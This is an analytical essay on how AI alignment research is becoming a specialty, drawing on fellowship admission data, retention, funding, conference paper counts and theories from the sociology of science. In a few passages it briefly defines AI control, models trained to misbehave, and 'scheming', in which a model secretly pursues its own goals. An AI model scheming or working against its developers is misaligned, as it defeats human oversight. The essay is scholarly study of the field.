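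An analyst also cannot tell from papers how people see themselves. Physicists who study epidemics might form one dense network but still call themselves physicists. Members of a small specialty might share a name, a society and an annual meeting but publish in the journals of six disciplines. The early members of the Environmental Mutagen Society worked in so many kinds of department that a search by department would hardly have shown them as a group.

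Much scientific work never becomes a formal paper. The scientists in Price's invisible colleges exchanged drafts and visited each other. Bettencourt and Kaiser expect informal contacts to show the same joining pattern as co-authorship, but they didn't measure those contacts. Companies often keep research internal, and their staff may publish only what helps recruit people or sell a product. In AI safety, some researchers also publish on blogs and online forums, which citation databases mostly leave out. Failed attempts are missing too, so a sociologist who wants to know why a specialty stayed small would need to talk to the people who gave up.

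## Who enters AI alignment, and what the theories predict

Publication records seldom show what researchers did before taking up a new subject, but training programmes ask every applicant about this. People usually seem to enter AI alignment through a fellowship, which pays them to work on a project with an experienced researcher for a few months. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring in the field, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish such programmes in 2026.

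The programmes' figures cover applicants, the people mentors select, and those who stay in the field afterwards. A theory can be right about one group and wrong about another. For example, crowding should affect who applies, while a sceptical judge can only affect who gets in.

### Five predictions

| Mechanism | What it predicts about entrants | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Most are junior people from fields with few posts | Many leave fields where jobs are plentiful |
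| High-status founding | Established insiders start the work, and juniors follow | Newcomers found many of the organisations |
| Cost of moving | Most come from machine learning or close to it | People from distant fields do equally well |
| Informal networks | Entrants already know somebody inside | Strangers win places as often as people with contacts |
| Status gradient | Migrants who gain pay and standing drop their old methods and identity | They still use both years later |

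The last prediction is inferred from Ben-David and Collins's work. They wrote about scientists who moved to a field of lower standing and kept their methods to protect their own standing. They did not study people who move to a field of higher standing, as many entrants to alignment may do.

### Applicants and their second queue

The most detailed figures come from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a non-profit fellowship. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants, a scoring system cut the pool to 804, and mentors chose from those. MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7 per cent of applicants. Many other fellowships accept less than 3 per cent, according to Żurek.

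Most MATS applicants are fairly junior. In the cohort before summer 2026, 35 per cent had reached bachelor's level, 36 per cent master's level and 28 per cent doctoral level, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The doctoral share had risen from 20 to 28 per cent over four cohorts. MATS lists it as 8 per cent for summer 2026, but the shares for that cohort add up to 75 per cent, so the drop may be an error in the data.

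Junior applicants are weak evidence for crowding, because a programme designed for newcomers will attract them anyway. The theory also requires them to come from fields with few posts, but the MATS table records the level of people's degrees, not the subject. Individual biographies give mixed evidence. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, which covers a different fellowship, lists a former Google software engineer and a man with a background in theoretical physics who had spent a decade as an investigative journalist. Software engineers have faced nothing like the shortage of chairs in German physiology, and the journalist had evidently found work outside physics long before he turned to AI.

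Completed applications to MATS rose from 1,296 to 2,210 between those two cohorts. Crowding would predict such a rise, because the United States had cut research grants the year before. But growing public interest in AI would also predict a rise, and MATS changed its application process that year, so the timing is only weak evidence for crowding.

Alignment, too, has more applicants than places. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4 per cent in summer 2025. MATS (2026) found that returning applicants did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them got through the early stages. Someone who applied to ten fellowships, with a 3 per cent chance at each, would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one place if the chances were independent. In practice the chances are not independent, because an application that is weak at one programme is usually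 weak at the next.

A physicist who gives up waiting for a professorship may therefore join an equally discouraging queue in AI alignment, though one that moves much faster and takes little time to join. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS. People with good prospects in their own fields can spare that much time, so the number of applicants is weak evidence of how many feel pushed out.

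### Established insiders

Frickel and Gross expected high-status people with a complaint about their field to start new movements. Among the early advocates of alignment, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, fits this prediction well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no degree and wrote mainly for readers online, does not fit it.

Newcomers have also founded many of the later organisations. Żurek cites a MATS report that 10 per cent of the programme's alumni from before 2025 had started their own AI safety organisation. Marius Hobbhahn has said that one of these, Apollo Research, would not exist without MATS.

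However, established people control who enters the field. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists mentors from Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. These mentors do not resemble the dissenters in Frickel and Gross's account, since several work for companies that build AI systems.

High-status insiders may have helped to start AI alignment, but not many of their senior peers have followed them into it. Żurek finds that the field has plenty of young researchers but too few experienced ones to supervise them, so organisations hire only the juniors who can work with little help.

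### Distance from machine learning

MATS gives applicants less credit for research that is further from their chosen mentors' work. For its empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, half of an applicant's score comes from research skill. According to MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS counts that half in full if the research is directly relevant to the mentors, at 85 per cent if it is adjacent and at 60 per cent if it is distant.

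Suppose two applicants each score 80 out of 100 for research, but one worked on the mentors' own topics and gets 40 points towards the total, while the other worked in a distant field and gets 24. Technical skill counts for 35 per cent of the total, so the second applicant needs a technical score about 46 points higher to reach the same total.

MATS set these discounts by judgment, then tried others on 480 applicants who had reached the mentors. None predicted the mentors' choices appreciably better than the original discounts. The test may not be sensitive enough to tell one discount from another, but it showed no sign that mentors rate outsiders more highly than the scoring system does.

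In the same analysis, applicants' skill in mathematics predicted selection well, but their skill in machine-learning engineering did not predict it at all. Part of the reason may be that everyone in the comparison had already passed a cut that rewarded machine-learning engineering. Applicants who were weak at it had to be strong in something else to pass, so the skill could matter a great deal in that cut and still not predict selection afterward.

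Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had chosen the empirical track, though applicants could choose more than one track. The empirical track made offers to 6.4 per cent of its applicants, compared with 5.2 per cent for theory and 3.8 per cent for policy and strategy.

MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. Similarly, in the study of doctoral applicants, the penalty for changing discipline was smaller when a recommender had published in the new one. The MATS finding supports the prediction about networks, but applicants with such a reference have usually done some safety research already and may be better prepared.

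Some programmes exist largely to teach outsiders what they lack. ARENA teaches about 30 people at a time the engineering skills that alignment research needs, and some of them go on to MATS. Another programme is for people with theoretical training. Its organisers told one enquirer, under *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, that a physics degree and some proof-based mathematics would be enough.

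Fellowships also pay for the move into a new field, which Myers found ordinary grants almost never do. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offers $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Over ten weeks the cash and computing come to roughly $30,000, far less than the $4 million in Myers's estimate. But Myers studied people who ran laboratories and needed an incentive to move, whereas fellows are mostly junior and already want to come. A small stipend removes an obstacle for them but would be unlikely to persuade a professor.

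### Higher pay and old identities

A neuroscientist who joins an AI company earns more, and her new employer may carry more prestige outside neuroscience than her old department. The derivation implies that she has little reason to protect her standing as a neuroscientist. It predicts that she will become a machine-learning researcher, stop calling herself a neuroscientist, and create no new kind of job for other neuroscientists to fill.

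Whether entrants gain depends on where they start and on what is measured. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a summary of the company's fellowship, gives a stipend of 4,300 Canadian dollars a week for four months, equivalent to about 224,000 a year. *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* advertises postdoctoral posts in Toronto, on the mathematics of interpreting AI systems, at 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. A new PhD would therefore earn about three times as much per week at the company. A software engineer who leaves Google for a MATS stipend takes a large pay cut, and Ryan Kidd of MATS has written that the fellowship is also less prestigious than a permanent job at a safety organisation.

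The two measures can also conflict. A pure mathematician's colleagues may think less of alignment than of number theory, even if alignment pays three times as much. If she cares more about pay, the theory predicts that she will give up proofs. If she cares more about her colleagues' opinion, she is in the position Ben-David and Collins ascribed to Wundt, and the theory predicts that she will try to make alignment more mathematical.

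The PIBBSS fellowship is the best place to look for hybrids. The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship keeps the old name. *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) with upcoming deadlines* describes three months in London with a stipend of $4,000 a month and help with housing. The fellowship recruits researchers from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics, political theory and other fields that study complex behaviour, and each works on a project connecting their home field with alignment.

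These fellows are only weak evidence against the derived prediction. They come from fields that tend to pay less than AI and they keep their old methods, but the organisers ask them to, so three months of such work shows little about what they would choose. What they publish and what they call themselves three years later would be much better evidence. *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* lists Anthropic, Google, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard among the places past fellows have gone, but does not give numbers. The split matters because the theory predicts that the fellows at Anthropic will have changed more than those at Oxford.

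Grants may preserve researchers' identities in their original fields better than jobs do. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds outside researchers and invites proposals from fields such as economics, cognitive science and complexity theory. An economist with one of these grants still needs the good opinion of an economics department. If the status-gradient argument is right, such grants should produce more hybrids than company jobs do.

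### Who stays

MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency and security. In an outside count, *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Chris Clay collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80 per cent were still in AI safety. He calls the estimate directional because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment. His count also includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni.

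People who have left the field have less reason to mention it. Clay found 218 of the 446 alumni that MATS counted. If 80 per cent of those he found had stayed, but only half of the others had, the share among all alumni would be about 65 per cent.

Winners of Myers's targeted grants drifted back towards their old work after four or five years. Most MATS alumni finished less than four years ago, so although these rates look much better, it is too early to compare the two programmes.

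The rates also don't show what fellowships achieve. Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants. In a MATS survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that determined might have entered the field without the programme. She suggests comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed, as Myers did with research grants. MATS could use the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, whom mentors thought good enough to rank, as the comparison group. One fellowship is probably too small to give a clear answer, so she recommends pooling several.

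Kidd replied that MATS aims to get people into the field sooner, and that this is valuable even for those who would have entered eventually. This is a fair defence of the programme, but it also means that the 75 per cent figure includes some people who were already entering the field.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey gives some support to the theory about networks. In it, 32 people credited the fellowship with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. In Bourdieu's terms, the last three are scientific capital in the new field. The 123 respondents chose to answer, so people who benefited from the programme are probably overrepresented.

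### Concern about AI risk

The theories include little about whether people think the work matters. Many entrants say they worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and programmes look for applicants who share that worry. MATS tells applicants that it wants people committed to reducing the danger, "not just a general career in AI".

MATS also tries to measure it. The summer 2026 application form asked people to rank the risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ranking. Mentors shortlisted 15.1 per cent of the fifth of applicants whose answers matched most closely and 3.8 per cent of the fifth whose answers matched least, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. Most of this difference arose before mentors saw the applications. The number of kinds of safety activity a person had taken part in predicted almost nothing.

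The score is an imperfect measure of concern, since a well-read careerist could learn the expected order. It is also evidence of how people were selected, not of why they applied. The 30 per cent who said they would have worked unpaid are better evidence of motive, though they were answering in hindsight about a hypothetical choice.

Concern about AI risk explains some moves that the other theories handle badly, such as an engineer giving up a good salary. The genetic toxicologists Frickel studied were also partly moved by alarm about a public danger. But concern cannot explain everything, since someone may care deeply about AI risk and also need a job. Żurek notes that people who are both experienced and committed are scarce, at least for senior operational posts. Organisations usually find junior people who are committed or senior people who are not. So far, the field has been much better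 at attracting people with less to give up.

### Do the odds justify the move?

Some advisers encourage people in mid-career to leave their jobs for AI safety. Dan MacKinlay argues in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) that neither the advisers nor the applicants have the data to know whether this is good advice. His example is a software engineer in her thirties who has saved enough for six months without pay. Searching for a job is worth the cost if

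λ × p × V > c

Here λ is the number of applications she makes a year, p is the chance that each succeeds, V is the value to her today of having the new job instead of the old one, and c is what a year of searching costs her. V includes the good she expects to do and any change in pay.

Suppose she would send 20 applications a year, V is $90,000 and c is $50,000. She breaks even when p is 2.8 per cent, which gives her about a one in four chance of getting a job from ten applications in six months. It can therefore be reasonable for her to try even though she will probably fail, and the more she values doing the work herself, the worse the odds she will accept.

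The calculation is different for the field, because someone else would have taken the job. MacKinlay shows that the benefit depends on how widely talent varies. If the best people are only moderately better than the rest, a successful applicant adds on average no more impact than a typical applicant would, however many people compete. If a few people are enormously better, success in a large pool suggests that the applicant may be one of them, and broad recruitment can be worthwhile.

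Even then, too many people may apply. With MacKinlay's illustrative numbers and a wide spread of talent, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but it stays worthwhile for individuals to apply until there are more than 178,000. These figures aren't forecasts, because they depend heavily on the spread of talent, which nobody has measured. His model also assumes that employers can see exactly how good each candidate is, but MATS's experience suggests they can't. In three cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

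MacKinlay thinks the problem is less serious for people early in their careers, who give up less by trying. The advice is most doubtful for the senior researchers whom Żurek says the field needs, because they have larger salaries and more standing to lose. MacKinlay suggests they apply for a few jobs, or for a grant to cover the transition, before they resign, and treat a rejection as evidence about their chances.

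## Whether alignment is becoming a lasting specialty

People who leave another career for AI alignment need the field to keep employing them. The theories suggest several things to check when judging whether it will. Ben-David and Collins looked for a named role that others could take over from its first holders. Mullins looked for regular training and for posts that institutions recognise as belonging to the group. Abbott stressed that many employers must hire the same kind of person. Frickel and Gross added places to publish and steady resources, which are safer if they come from more than one source. Bettencourt and colleagues found that successful fields also have a connected network of co-authors.

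A field can have some of these without the others. German experimental psychologists had laboratories, journals and students before 1914, but universities still hired them as philosophers. Most of the evidence on alignment covers AI safety as a whole, because people who count papers, staff or grants seldom separate the two.

### Safety papers at three conferences

Researchers in machine learning publish mainly at conferences, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are among the most important. A project published in 2026 used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper these conferences had accepted since 2019, 55,794 in all. The model sorted each paper into one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, including misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It found 2,328 safety papers:

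| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3 per cent |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7 per cent |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7 per cent |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0 per cent |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5 per cent |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2 per cent |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1 per cent |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3 per cent |

The figures for 2026 leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

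Safety overlaps with neighbouring topics, so some papers are hard to classify. A paper on why a chatbot invents facts could count as safety or as reliability, and the model classified papers from their abstracts alone. The count also misses rejected papers, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It is therefore a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the field's size.

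A separate count across a wider set of venues supports the trend. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on how AI safety research treats harm to Black people, found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of those accepted, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The two counts also classify papers differently, but their 2025 shares are within half a percentage point of each other.

### What the slowing growth shows

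Dividing each year's share by the one before gives growth factors of about 2.8, 1.5 and 1.4 for 2024, 2025 and 2026. In the logistic model, growth slows in this way as an area approaches its ceiling. Three successive yearly shares, a, b and c, are enough to calculate the ceiling K:

K = (2abc − b²(a + c)) / (ac − b²)

The formula gives a ceiling of about 7 per cent when applied to the shares for 2023 to 2025, and the field passed that ceiling the following year. It gives about 17 per cent for 2024 to 2026, but this estimate is extremely sensitive to the 2026 share. If that share turns out to be 8.0 per cent once NeurIPS is included, the ceiling falls to about 12 per cent, and if it is 8.7 per cent, the ceiling rises to about 50 per cent.

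The model also assumes a fixed ceiling. The spread of chatbots probably contributed a lot to the 2024 jump, because it gave far more researchers a system to study and a reason to worry about it. Another change of that size, in either direction, would make the calculation useless. Some authors may also have started calling work they already did safety research, which would raise the count without adding anyone to the field.

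### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100. By these estimates, the total grew by about 40 per cent a year and the technical part by about 26 per cent.

The author listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people in each work on safety. For earlier years he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 people in every year since 2010. This overstates the size of the early field and understates its growth, which is why the curve he fitted to the technical staff rises by only 21 per cent a year. One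 reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, while the method implies about 50.

Most of the other objections in the comments were that the total is too low. Readers were surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, not 10, and said that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this that the latest total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. But some non-technical entries are probably too high. A member of one Cambridge centre, which the post counts as 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of highly advanced AI. Comments on the author's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future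 Number of AI Safety Researchers*, had objected to similar overcounting and said that one Washington think tank, which the 2025 list counts as 20 people, had well under ten safety researchers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the number of people in training. Żurek expects at least 2,000 people to finish fellowships and similar programmes in 2026. A workforce of 1,100 that grows by 40 per cent adds 440 posts in a year, and one of 2,200 adds 880. Even allowing for fellows who attend more than one programme or are still students, there seem to be far more trainees than new posts. Yet Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of the former fellows he traced had stayed in AI safety. Either the headcount misses many of the places where they work, or many of them are supported by short grants and further fellowships.

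### Roles, training and university posts

Alignment researchers have a recognisable role, but its boundaries are disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) considered the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They found that researchers and organisations in the field often talk in ways that don't fit it. This definition would make someone who studies racial bias in hiring software an AI safety researcher, which would surprise many people in both areas.

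Training is the field's strongest point, though most of it happens outside universities. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists fellowships, residencies and courses that accept outsiders, and reports that most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. This makes entry easy, but also means that no qualification identifies someone as an alignment researcher the way a sociology degree identifies a sociologist.

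Universities train some of the field's researchers too. The university groups in the 2025 headcount add up to about 130 of the 604 technical staff at active organisations. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told the news outlet Transformer that safety was a very hot topic and that universities had no shortage of students for it. The same article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, reports that a typical stipend for a doctorate in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

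Funding for doctoral students is also short-term. Mace AI (2026), a company, is paying for one doctoral student in AI safety at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the programme. A doctorate takes four to six years, so a student with either kind of support needs a supervisor who can find other funding.

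Whether departments replace a specialty's professors when they leave is a better test of the specialty than how many students it has. In 2024, Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed, and so did Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the oldest centres in the area. A department that loses its only macroeconomist will normally advertise for another, but a computer science department that loses an alignment researcher has no obligation to hire another.

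The headcount lists only three closures among about 70 technical organisations, but a 2025 search would find surviving organisations more easily than closed ones. More than 50 of those listed date from 2021 or later, so few of them have had to replace their founders.

### Forums, conferences and the inner circle

AI safety's own publications are mostly informal. Many alignment researchers post their results on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers must first earn the trust of existing members. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even fast conferences take about three months, which he considers far too long in AI. Researchers outside universities had told David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, that they didn't write conference papers because everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they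 didn't know how, and they were busy.

As a result, a map of the field drawn from conference papers would almost leave out some subjects that matter a great deal in the inner circle. The 2026 classification found only nine papers on AI control, which means guarding against a model that may be working against its developers, and five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them.

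In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that this inner circle is an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It formed from overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival. They describe four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. A student might join a reading group, find a job through the community's career advice, and then post research on the forums that first interested her. As members move into companies, universities and government, they take the community's assumptions with them.

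This resembles Price's invisible colleges, with moral conviction and a recruitment system added. It doesn't show that the community's claims are false, and Ahmed and colleagues present their study as a way to help evaluate them. The phage group also had shared rules, a course for recruits and a strong sense of mission. The concern is that members may check one another's work too gently. Transformer quotes a paper on research into AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The paper warns that a small, close-knit set of researchers may over-interpret what models do, as researchers on ape language did half a century ago. Transformer, which receives most of its money from the field's biggest funder, makes the same general criticism.

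*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts much of Ahmed and colleagues' diagnosis, including that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks an intellectual monoculture, but objects that they propose no minimum standards for research. It offers a code under which researchers would share their data and tools publicly, document their methods and disclose how they tested a system for failures, so that outsiders could challenge the results. The code would answer the criticism if researchers followed it, but a forum whose members value speed has less reason than a journal to refuse work that breaks the rules.

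In Mullins's terms, the inner circle looks like a cluster that is turning into a specialty. Its members know they are a group, live mainly around London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and rely heavily on personal connections. But recruitment now runs on an annual cycle, and former fellows work at dozens of organisations, which are both signs of a specialty. In 2022 the Future Fund, a large new source of grants, dissolved when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. This partly tested the cluster's dependence on money, and Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving afterwards.

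### Safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions and a lack of accountability. Some of them argue that safety researchers draw money and attention away from these harms toward speculative disasters. Some engineers reply that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into a system. Abbott's theory of how disciplines split seems to fit this dispute well.

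Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then linked co-authors among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. The other 78 per cent had a single paper, much like the transients in Crane's study, though many may be too new to have a second.

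In a study of AI safety and AI ethics researchers, 83.1 per cent of co-author links joined people in the same group. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. Of every 100 links, that works out to about 47 within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If researchers with the same numbers of links had chosen partners without regard to group, about 51 of the 100 would have stayed within a group, so the two groups are much more separate than chance would produce.

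It may look larger than it is, because the three percentages are consistent only if the calculation uses two categories, safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller label 51 per cent of the repeat authors "mixed", so they either left these people out or assigned each of them to one side. The label is also broad, since an author needs only a few keywords from the other list to count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the groups. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random.

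The paper counts look like the peaceful kind of split that Abbott expects in a growing field. *Whose Safety?* reports that ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and kept a 5 to 7 per cent share while safety overtook them. Ethics did not lose papers to safety, though the counts don't cover grants or press attention.

If Abbott's cycle of rediscovery holds, safety researchers should take up the ethicists' questions, but there is little sign of this so far. *Whose Safety?* found that research on racial harm grew only as fast as ethics research did, and that it stayed mostly in three venues where safety researchers seldom publish. Of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics in the four machine-learning venues it examined, 30 were about race. However, Abbott's cycles take about a generation, so five years is too short to count against his theory.

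A more basic difficulty is that safety and ethics may never have been one field. Roytburg and Miller trace safety to philosophical arguments about superintelligent machines, and ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. If so, they are better described as two separate fields that came to work in the same area. They do overlap: safety researchers who try to read a model's inner workings and ethicists who demand transparency both object to systems that nobody can explain.

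Judged by formal conferences, ethics is further along than safety in becoming a separate specialty. In 2025, about 31 per cent of ethics papers appeared outside the mainstream venues, compared with 2 per cent of safety papers.

### Who pays

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the small grant-making platform Manifund, estimates each philanthropic funder's giving for 2025 and 2026. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million and the other funders with a figure gave about $157 million between them, so Coefficient's share was about 72 per cent. For 2026 the bulletin forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient and about $850 million from everyone else, which would lower its share to about 54 per cent.

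These figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. Coefficient's figures also cover catastrophic risks other than AI, and the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is uncertain because the foundation has not published its list of AI grants.

The funders are also less separate than they appear, because some of their money comes from the same people. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund for years distributed the money of one donor, Jaan Tallinn. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, it gave about $34 million in 2025, 86 per cent of it to AI. In 2026 Moskovitz became its second donor, and he is paying for $29 million of its $63 million main round. Coefficient has also begun to attract other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter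 from the CEO* says that it directed more than $200 million that year from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, across all its causes.

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that the number of funders matters less than whether anyone could take over as a grantee's main supporter, and he thinks that for many organisations nobody could. He reports sitting in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He concedes that a field with many independent funders is more likely to contain one who backs something harmful, and that new funders would make worse grants at first. He also acknowledges that his own firm would gain from a larger market for advice.

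This dependence appears weaker in the conference papers. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about 5 per cent, and the next most common philanthropist appears in ten. If Coefficient stopped giving, most of the safety research at ICML would probably continue, but many of the fellowships and non-profit laboratories would be in serious trouble.

Companies are the other large source of support, and the bulletin excludes their spending on their own safety teams. Some also fund outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own training service, which can pay for experiments but not salaries. Governments also contribute. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled research fund of more than £27 million, but its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and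 Microsoft.

A company can also decide what its researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. At such a company, the employer has to approve a result before Bourdieu's critical competitors can judge it.

### Three possible futures

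The best evidence that alignment is becoming a specialty with its own institutions is the money now going into permanent organisations. Manifund's bulletin reports that Coefficient has granted $160 million to the organisation Resolution, more than all the other listed funders gave in 2025. Coefficient has also given more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Governments have created employers as well. The 2025 headcount lists about 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute and 50 at the European AI Office. These offices could create a lasting demand for safety researchers, as the Toxic Substances Control Act did for genetic toxicologists. But most of the institutions are only a few years old, and almost none award degrees.

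The main evidence on whether machine learning is absorbing alignment comes from conference data. The 2026 classification searched the full text of safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, programmes and funders. It linked 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 to at least one of them, but only 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve for 2026. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, while the number of other papers grew about 200-fold. If this continues, alignment could become something every machine-learning researcher learns, as every biologist learns statistics, and a separate group of specialists would have less to do, as happened in genetic toxicology.

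The drop from 56 to 16 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because the first figure comes from nine papers, too few to be reliable. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links. More seriously, a professor who has worked on alignment for years but belongs to no organisation on the list counts as an outsider. The figures show that safety research has spread far beyond its original organisations, but not whether the new authors see themselves as safety researchers or will write a second paper.

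Alignment could split into several specialties. The natural candidates are interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and evaluation, which tests what a model can and will do. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the conference papers, or 28 per cent, and has been the largest safety topic since 2023. By the headcount's categories, about 120 of the 604 technical staff work on interpretability and about 100 on evaluation. Interpretability researchers share difficult techniques, as protein crystallographers do, and could use them for purposes other than safety. Evaluators have their own customers in governments and AI companies.

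The parts still have a lot in common, though. The same fellowships train people for both, and the same donors pay for much of the work. Interpretability could also become part of an older specialty. Language-processing researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods and ignore mainstream conferences, which at least suggests they see the subject as partly theirs. Fashions also change quickly, and Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the area. An analyst could test for a split by checking whether interpretability and evaluation papers still cite each other, but the 2026 classification lists citation analysis as future work.

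These outcomes can happen together, because the conference authors and the inner circle depend on different employers. Machine-learning departments could absorb the training methods that make chatbots behave well, while non-profits and government institutes support a smaller specialty in subjects such as AI control.

### If AI systems do the research

All the theories assume that a field needs new people. AI systems can now do some of the coding and analysis that junior researchers used to do, and MATS already budgets more for each fellow's computing than for their stipend.

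Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 8 per cent of them leave each year. It needs 80 newcomers a year to stay the same size, and 330 in a year to grow by a quarter that year. If employers give most junior work to AI systems and hire only 30 people a year, the field will slowly shrink towards 375 researchers (30/0.08). It might publish more papers than before throughout the decline, so counting papers would not reveal that it was shrinking.

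A smaller field could still do its job if each researcher achieved more, but researchers would then need the experience to judge work done by AI systems whose reliability is itself in question. People have mostly gained that experience by doing junior work under someone who already had it. An employer that trains a junior researcher pays the whole cost, and a competitor can then hire her, so few employers have much reason to pay for training they no longer need. Charities now cover much of that cost through the fellowships, which is another reason to worry about the field having one main donor.
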